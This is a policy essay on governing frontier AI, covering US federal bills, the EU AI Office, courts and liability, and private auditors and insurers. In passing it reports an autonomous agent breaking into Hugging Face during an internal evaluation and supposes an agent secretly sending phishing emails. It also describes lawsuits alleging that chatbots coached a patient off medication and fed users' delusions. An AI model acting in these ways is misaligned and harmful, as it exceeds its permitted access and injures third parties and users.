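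Finally, the developer needs a way to appeal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the government to be able to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment, also wants the procedure to be fair and clearly defined. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can seek a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary has to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. If it is an emergency order, the model stays off during the appeal. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 requires the government to go to court first, so the model stays on until the government persuades a judge.

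### The proposals before Congress

The table compares the main federal proposals. The Trahan row shows only what her November revisions would change.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers review | Power to block or correct, and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations | No release by a developer that refuses to take part; fine of at least $1 million a day |
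| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce Secretary, after referrals from licensed private auditors | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer developers | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model; up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an order |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November revisions | Adds an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | Adds AI systems that help to build new models | Adds audits of that work and wider incident reporting |
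| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government, with outside reviewers | Frontier models | Emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger; civil penalties |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regular reviews by outside evaluators, who report imminent risks within 72 hours | Court order halting the model |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST sets standards; government and independent experts test | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Audits against federal standards before release |
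| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | First release, and release after substantial changes | Release generally depends on NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |

Few of these proposals would create the agency that supporters of a dedicated regulator describe. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make testing compulsory and penalise companies that don't take part, but it includes no power to block a model that tests badly. It is better understood as a way to find out what sort of regulator to build. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, with options including licensing and a new agency. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

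The FRONTIER Act comes closer in some ways. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check the largest developers. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. But Sexton observes that nobody, in government or outside it, has to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. The Secretary acts only in an emergency, which the bill defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

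No known AI incident had reached that level by early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An emergency order would therefore rest on a prediction that the Secretary would have to defend before a judge, which is a reason to want expert staff behind the order. The emergency power would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill would probably make a repeat of the Fable 5 directive harder to defend.

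The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's revisions put that balance at risk. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. One change would let states keep their own stricter laws. Trahan released a summary on 19 November, but the bill's new text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

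The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have published an outline and are still asking experts for comments on the text. The outline includes safety plans, incident reports and what Maloy calls "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Cantwell's framework would require more before release, including confirmation by independent auditors that a developer meets federal standards, according to MeriTalk. Her framework matters because she is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, but she has not turned it into a bill.

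Anthropic's draft drew the sharpest criticism. Its evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the department's experts, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, attributes the design to the company's experience with a capricious executive branch. That motive is self-interested, but the events of June give the company's fear of the executive some basis. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers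 had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has since moved towards supporting a stronger regulator. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Under the outline, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

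Few of these proposals include full gates, partly because of what legislators have been willing to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's AI Act up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This year's incidents may have changed what legislators will pass, and the new Congress has not yet voted on any of these proposals.

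### The European AI Office and the British proposal

The European Union already has a specialised body with powers over frontier models, the AI Office. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including engineers, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

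These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly, including through its source code, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. Europe therefore has a regulator that can learn about a model early and remove it later, but developers do not need its permission before release, as they would under Gottheimer and Lawler's proposal.

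The Office's main work before August 2026 was organising a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can follow the code to show that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A regulator can therefore get most leading developers to accept common methods before it can fine them, although the prospect of fines probably helped. But this is weak evidence that the Office could win a case against a developer that resists. Four months is also a short time for a contested case, which would require document requests, an evaluation, an order and a court review.

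Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators, each in its own field. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's concern is human rights, so its argument supports a regulator that does much more than test frontier models. If that regulator also handled complaints about hiring software or facial recognition, it could end up with little time for frontier models. The government's update on its AI plans, published a week earlier, listed no bill on frontier AI.

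### Whether a model is enough like a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual template for a powerful AI agency, but critics reply that AI development has no natural point at which a regulator could approve or block a product. A drug company submits its trial results and cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it for a stated use. An AI developer may use a frontier model internally for months before release, keep training it afterwards, and connect it to new tools that change what it can do. The model also has no stated use, so a test before release reveals less than a drug trial does.

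The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, illustrates the problem. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke in during an internal evaluation, so a check at the point of release would not have stopped it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would not have stopped it either. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing.

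Supporters can reply that the FDA has several gates. A company must file an application before it first gives a new drug to people, then wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. After approval, the company needs permission for major changes to how the drug is made but can report minor ones once a year. An AI regulator could copy this by requiring an assessment before a model's first internal use, approval for release, and fresh approval for large changes. Amodei's outline includes the assessment, and the American AI Security Act includes both approvals. This answers the claim that AI has no natural gate, but it makes the regulator's job larger. An agency that follows a model from its first internal use onwards works more like a bank's resident examiners than like an office that receives applications.

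Critics also point to delay. Sexton, who favours vetting, warns that frontier models appear every few months while the FDA can take years. One of his sources reports that in June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. The FDA is slow partly because it waits to see whether patients get better, and testing a model takes much less time. That explanation is less convincing for the sunscreen ingredient, which people abroad had already used for so long. Officials take more blame for a dangerous product they approved than for a useful one they held up, so they have reason to be slow even when the evidence is good.

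Under the American AI Security Act, a review could take at most 60 days, after which the developer could release the model. If a company replaced its main model every six months, that would be a third of the cycle. The company would lose less if the review overlapped with its own testing, and more if rivals abroad faced no review.

### Rules that lag the technology

A regulator's rules may be out of date by the time they take effect. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, replies that a law need not contain technical rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a broad goal and leaves the methods to the IVOs, while the Under Secretary reviews the minimum requirements for safety plans every year. If new technology makes an IVO's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence. This answers much of the objection, but it brings the uncertainty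 that Posner identified in broad standards.

The thresholds are a harder problem, because legislators wrote numbers into the bills. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's limit of 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. King points out that if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the most dangerous model could fall below the limit. He would let the Under Secretary move the limit in either direction and also cover any model that scores highly enough on tests of dangerous abilities. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is stricter, since the Energy Secretary could change its definition only if Congress passed a new law approving the change. This restriction protects companies from an agency that keeps widening its reach, but Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law, would have to act every time the technology outgrew the definition.

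### Finding the staff

CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton reports wide agreement that it needs more. He wants at least $100 million, a figure that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also supports. As a rough estimate, if each specialist cost $500,000 a year including equipment and computing, $15 million would pay for 30 people, or 6 for each of five developers, while $100 million would pay for 200, or 40 for each.

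Higher pay helps a regulator recruit specialists, but a government salary cannot match what a developer pays its best researchers. Some specialists will still accept less for work they think is important. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it only tests models and cannot regulate. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, which would have to be built from nothing and would hire from the same few specialists.

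The agency would be cheap compared with the companies it would oversee. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. An annual agency budget of $100 million would be about 3% of that, which is affordable but too little to close the gap in knowledge between the agency and the company.

### One approach for everyone

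Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, makes a more basic objection. A central regulator has to pick one approach to safety. If that approach is wrong, it is wrong for every developer, and nobody finds out because no company is doing things differently. Ball prefers licensed private auditors, who could try different methods and let the government compare the results. He still wants the government to keep its own experts, and Sexton cites him among those who think CAISI needs more resources.

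The strength of this objection depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a model with the same hidden danger, and that any testing method has a 10% chance of missing it. If one regulator tests all five models with one method, there is a 10% chance that all five pass, and otherwise none does. If five auditors each test one model using unrelated methods, the chance that all five pass falls to 0.001%, but the chance that at least one passes rises to 41%. The average number of models that pass is 0.5 in both cases. If a single dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster, the central regulator is safer.

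Using several methods is better, however, when the mistake is rejecting harmless models. If a method has a 10% chance of making that mistake, one regulator has a 10% chance of keeping all five models off the market. With five different methods, the public will almost certainly get at least some of them. Ball's argument is therefore strongest on lost benefits and weakest on the catastrophic risks that most of these bills are about. His point about learning holds in both cases, because a government that sees five methods at work can discover that one of them is bad.

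A single agency could get some of that advantage by having separate teams examine the same model with different methods and letting any of them raise an alarm. Five unrelated methods applied to one model would all miss the danger only 0.001% of the time, though they would also raise more false alarms. The FRONTIER Act is less decentralised than it looks, because although each of the largest developers chooses its own IVO, the same Under Secretary has to approve every part of every IVO's plan before granting it a licence. If that official is wrong about what safety requires, all the IVOs may make the same mistake.

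## The case for courts and liability

If a single regulator picks the wrong approach to safety, every developer has to follow it. Courts divide the decision among many judges and juries, and they can act without a new law from Congress. A person injured by an AI system can already sue its developer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully hurt them. State judges have made most tort law, case by case. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), tort law applies to a vast range of risky activities by default, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

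### How a claim works

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her seizure medicine. Her parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal over about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that she had used a model it has since withdrawn. The allegations are unproven, but they show what a claim has to contain.

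Her parents first have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. That should be fairly easy for a user, since a company owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Showing a duty is harder when a criminal uses the product to hurt someone else. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families have sued OpenAI over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts now tend to excuse a company when a criminal's misuse was unforeseeable, and AI developers have made that defense harder to use by warning publicly about misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable crimes.

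The parents then have to prove breach, meaning that OpenAI took less than reasonable care. Judges and juries look at what experts recommend, what the rest of the industry does and what the law requires. The parents' lawyers rely on OpenAI's own published rulebook for its models. In it, refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule that users cannot override, but the guidance against regulated medical advice carries less weight. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard Wan needed. Four of the other families suing OpenAI use negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law itself counts as carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately helping or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

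Causation is often the hardest step. A plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link is close enough to hold the company responsible. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). One set of conversations can also raise several questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, partly because whether the chatbot caused her death is a different question from whether it caused his (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

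Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises. Death and physical injury count, but other harms may not. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against DraftKings, a gambling company, because New York law requires physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. If an AI system swayed an election, there might be nobody with a claim.

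A family has to succeed at all four steps. If it had an independent 70% chance at each, it would win only 24% of the time. In Shavell's model, such a low chance of winning has the same effect as a low q, because the company expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm it does.

During discovery, which takes place before trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. Judges often delay discovery until they have decided whether to dismiss the case, so a developer that wins dismissal may never have to hand over its documents. In the Wan case, discovery could reveal what OpenAI's staff knew about the model's medical advice and whether anyone had proposed a stricter rule.

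### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The liability standard a court applies determines how much of this a plaintiff has to prove. Under negligence, the default standard, the plaintiff must prove breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who ask a new model to write a computer worm as a test. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The victims would have to show that reasonable care would have contained the worm.

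Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. They ask how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Building a frontier model could conceivably qualify, since few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large. But judges rarely add to the list, and they usually stop applying strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That second limit may matter less while a model runs only on the developer's own computers, but it would matter a great deal once the developer had published the weights.

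Product liability covers defective products, including those with unsafe designs or inadequate warnings. In practice, it mixes strict rules with rules close to negligence, and the mixture varies by state. It applies only to products, and most courts that have considered software on its own have not treated it as a product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the California cases, and a court that accepted this label would end the product claims, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI told the Florida court much the same (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

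The best-known ruling on this question is in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims over the chatbot's design and warnings go ahead. Lawyers disagree about whether the court treated the chatbot as a product. The National Law Review article says it did, because the claims concerned specific design features, while the Mondaq article says it left the question open. Either way, the ruling came before any trial and does not bind other courts.

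### What courts can do that an agency might not

Courts can deal with harms that no official thought to write a rule about. No American regulator had a standard for chatbots that flatter a user's delusions when the first families sued, but they could sue anyway because the duty of reasonable care already covered whatever the chatbot did. A judge or jury can also examine one company's conduct in detail, whereas the regulator in Shavell's model had to set one standard for everyone.

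Courts are also harder to lobby than a single agency. A company that wins over the head of an agency has solved its problem nationally, whereas tort cases go to many judges in many states. OpenAI now has to defend itself in the courts of ten states, including Florida and California. But a state legislature can change the rules for all its judges with one statute, and businesses have campaigned for such "tort reform" for decades.

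Courts can also order a company to produce documents that it would not volunteer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), they worked unpaid and without all the relevant files, and so could not settle some basic questions. If Hugging Face had sued, it could have asked a judge to order OpenAI to produce those files. A regulator with a right of entry could also demand them, but the United States has no such regulator.

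Liability may also lead companies to do more than the rules require, as Posner argued about drug makers. A company that follows every regulation can still lose a negligence case if it ignores precautions that its competitors take. If it breaks a regulation, its victims can use the violation as evidence, so it risks damages as well as a fine.

### Weil's proposal

In *The case for AI liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues for going further than existing law because negligence is too narrow a test. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. In an AI case, he expects a court to consider whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system when so little is known about controlling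 it. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm whether or not it had been negligent, so the developer would have a reason to consider both questions itself.

Weil cares most about people who never chose to use the product. Customers can influence a developer by switching to a competitor, but a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals cannot. Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which he helped to design, addresses this problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly sends phishing emails. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the victims could still make the developer pay by proving that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably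 have foreseen it.

He also thinks liability suits a field in which experts disagree about the danger. A regulator has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may be too lenient or too strict. Under liability, a company pays for the harm that actually happens, and officials do not have to agree on the risk beforehand.

Under liability, however, the developer has to estimate the danger before the harm happens. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize's value. The company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its risks. The threat of damages would then hold back careful companies more than reckless ones.

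Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. In separate work on catastrophic risk, Weil proposes covering them by increasing the damages in smaller cases. As an invented example, suppose a badly made model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. If the same flaw is also likely to cause ten injuries worth $1 million each, courts could add $10 million to the damages in each case. The developer would then expect to pay $110 million, the full expected cost of the flaw, even if no disaster occurred.

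This is a clever answer to the problem of judgment-proof developers, but it requires agreement about the risk, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. A jury would add $100,000 to each award if it put the chance of disaster at 1 in a million, and $100 million if it put the chance at 1 in 1,000. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is already at that limit.

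### What the AI lawsuits have delivered

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following a long attachment to the company's chatbots. She claimed that the company had failed to build proper safeguards and had not responded adequately when he talked about self-harm. In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025. The lawsuits probably helped bring about that change, but parents and the press were also putting pressure on the company.

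By October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt, after the lawsuits and difficulty earning revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). People it harmed who had not yet settled may recover little from the company. Google was a defendant in the settled cases and could pay, but not every AI company has a wealthy partner that victims can sue.

OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve of them to be managed together, a procedure also used for asbestos and opioid claims. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market with too little testing and designed it to agree with users, even those who were delusional or suicidal. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed three more, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI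 negligence* (2026)). On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026)).

The reported rulings in the OpenAI suits have mostly concerned procedure, so they reveal little about who would win at trial. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the complaints, from its consumer app on 13 February. But critics had long called the model too agreeable and OpenAI had newer ones, so the company might have withdrawn it even without the lawsuits.

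The largest known payment in a lawsuit over AI is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of books. Copyright law sets a minimum sum for each infringed work, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove how much money they had lost on each copy, and the downloads left a clear record. Victims of a chatbot or a cyberattack have neither a legal minimum nor a clear record to rely on.

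### Social media as a precedent

Congress never created a regulator for social media, and much of the oversight has come from lawsuits instead. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user and awarded millions of dollars. The companies argued that they were protected by the First Amendment and by Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June because the jury had evidence that Instagram's design had done harm regardless of any content. Meta expects to win on appeal. Section 230 may help AI developers even less, since a chatbot writes its own replies.

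A much larger case ended in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive for children and of hiding the risks. The trial began on 18 August, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The deal covers 47 states. A federal judge approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

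By default, teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6am, which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. About three years after the states filed it, the lawsuit has produced something like a small regulator for one company.

If Meta pays the full settlement evenly over ten years, it will pay less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion each year. Florida stayed out of the deal, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts" (Common Dreams, *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*). About $5.3 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes and together paying the same amount (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). This condition shows a weakness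 of regulating through lawsuits. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so the states had to make part of the money depend on Meta's competitors, whereas a regulator could have set one rule for all three platforms.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that three decades without a social media framework had left people to rely on tort liability. That is true of the California jury's verdict but less true of the Meta settlement, where government lawyers sued for the states, mainly under consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's privacy. The settlement is better evidence for courts than for tort law, because the judge was enforcing rules that legislators had written.

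The record on discovery is also mixed. Lawyers may learn a great deal from a company's files that the public never sees. The public first learned what Meta knew about Instagram's effect on teenage girls from The Wall Street Journal in 2021, two years before the states sued. The head of Instagram and a former engineering director took the witness stand in the states' case, but the parties settled before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify. The judge also questioned Meta's use of attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold its communications with its lawyers. In June YouTube settled with another teenager on confidential terms (CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026)).

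### Cost, delay and vague duties

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues against relying on courts in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*. It says that lawyers and overheads take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on torts. Even if that figure is right, it matters more for compensation than for deterrence. A company that pays $10 million has the same reason to be careful whether the money goes to a victim or a lawyer. But high costs do weaken deterrence, because people with small losses won't sue.

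Delay is a harder objection to answer. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from its app eight months before Wan's parents sued, and an appeal could add years. By then, a ruling on how to design GPT-4o safely may have little bearing on the models on sale. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that most claims settle before judgment, so courts seldom get the chance to clarify the law. They also think the prospect of a long lawsuit can make a company more careful, which is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect.

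R Street's third complaint is that duties such as "reasonable care" are too vague for developers to plan around. It criticises the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, for exposing developers to liability under open-ended standards. It expects developers to avoid making useful products as a result, and fears that only the largest companies could afford the lawsuits. The second concern matters little for frontier models, whose developers are already among the richest companies in the world. Strict liability would remove the vagueness, since developers would not have to guess what a jury thinks is reasonable, but it would make them pay even for harms that no sensible precaution could have prevented. R Street accepts liability where defective systems cause tangible injuries, so it disagrees with Weil mainly about how far liability should extend.

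Negligence liability can discourage safety research, because a developer that investigates a risk and records its findings may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require the research, or count it in the developer's favour.

### The problem of proving the cause

R Street also describes a "causation maze", in which one company trains a model, another modifies it, a third builds it into a product, and a victim has to work out whose mistake caused the harm. This is unusually easy in the chatbot cases, because one company made both the model and the app, and the conversations survive in writing. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. That families have managed to get chatbot cases before a judge is therefore weak evidence that victims of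 a cyberattack could do the same.

Legislators can make it easier to bring these claims. Rhode Island's bill would make the developer responsible when no one further down the chain is at fault. The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for the EU the question Americans have argued over with ChatGPT. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court will presume that the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

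Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property. If an AI agent wrecked a company's network, the company would need some other legal basis for a claim. National courts have not yet had time to apply the new rules, so nobody knows how readily they will presume causation.

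### Whether to choose regulation first

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law is a useful supplement to regulation but a poor substitute for it, and that a government forced to choose between them should probably choose regulation. Their main reasons are that victims often cannot prove causation, the law develops slowly, some social harms give nobody grounds to sue, and a developer may be unable to pay damages. They also doubt that judges and juries have the technical knowledge to decide these cases, and point out that many of the best expert witnesses have close ties to the developers.

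Weil would instead make liability the main tool of AI policy. He thinks that regulators know too little to choose the right precautions in advance, and that developers have little reason to keep making a model safer once it is approved. The disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. His argument is strongest for injuries that are frequent, traceable and small enough for a developer to pay for, because developers then have both a reason to prevent them and the knowledge to do so. Liability is much less reliable against a single disaster or an attack that nobody can trace.

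Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that tort law could fill the gap until Congress passed a regulatory law, which it still has not done.

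## The case for markets, insurers and licensed private auditors

A family that sues a developer has to prove its case, which can take years. A customer who distrusts a model can stop paying for it the same day, and an insurer can refuse to cover its developer, without proving anything. Supporters of private oversight want this kind of pressure to provide much of the oversight that others would assign to a regulator. Customers, investors and rivals can apply it without new laws. Insurers would probably need Congress to make developers buy enough cover, and private auditors who check developers on the public's behalf need a government body to license them.

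### Customers, investors and rivals

Customer pressure works best when the product could hurt the buyer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives the example of UL, a private laboratory that has tested electrical goods for more than a century. Manufacturers pay UL to test their own products, which could encourage leniency, but they have reason to pay for a serious test because buyers don't want their houses to burn down. Buyers of frontier models have no such reason to press for safety when a model hurts somebody else. A law firm that used OpenAI's models to draft contracts lost nothing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it had little reason to switch.

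Chatbots are closer to electrical goods, since the user is often the person at risk. Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026, but the lawsuits against it may have contributed more to that than customers rejecting an unsafe product.

Cautious buyers need a way to compare AI developers. California's 2025 transparency law makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they deal with catastrophic risks. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that xAI complies with a bare-bones document in general terms, while its competitors typically say much more. Buyers can't tell from this whether xAI's safeguards are worse. Audits could help. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, advises investors to ask whether a company has had an audit and how it fixed any problems the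 auditor found.

In 2026 investors also gave developers reasons to hurry. In July Moonshot, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI-related shares fell, according to Claims Journal, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. One fall in share prices is weak evidence of pressure to hurry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Both were considering stock market listings, which would let investors punish accidents more visibly, but investors could also punish delays.

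Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why competition may discourage safety, even though a developer could win customers by being safer. Developers are racing for market share, which favours spending on new abilities over safety. Competitors can copy safety research without paying for it, so each developer does too little of it. Developers also share a reputation, so an AI accident as notorious as the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt them all, including the careful ones. If five companies shared that damage equally, each would count only a fifth of it when deciding how careful to be.

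Criminals can use AI to attack banks, even banks that never buy it. Claims Journal reports that Wall Street firms wanted to reduce AI's cybersecurity risks and that the administration designed an oversight plan partly to satisfy them. If companies with that much money turn to the government, contracts probably can't give them the protection they want.

### How insurance can reduce harm

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, since someone else will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the developer pay the first part of any loss, base the premium on the developer's record, monitor the developer, and refuse coverage unless the developer follows certain practices. The insurer can also pay for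 safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Insurance then reduces harm if the insurer's incentives are closer to society's than the developer's were without insurance.

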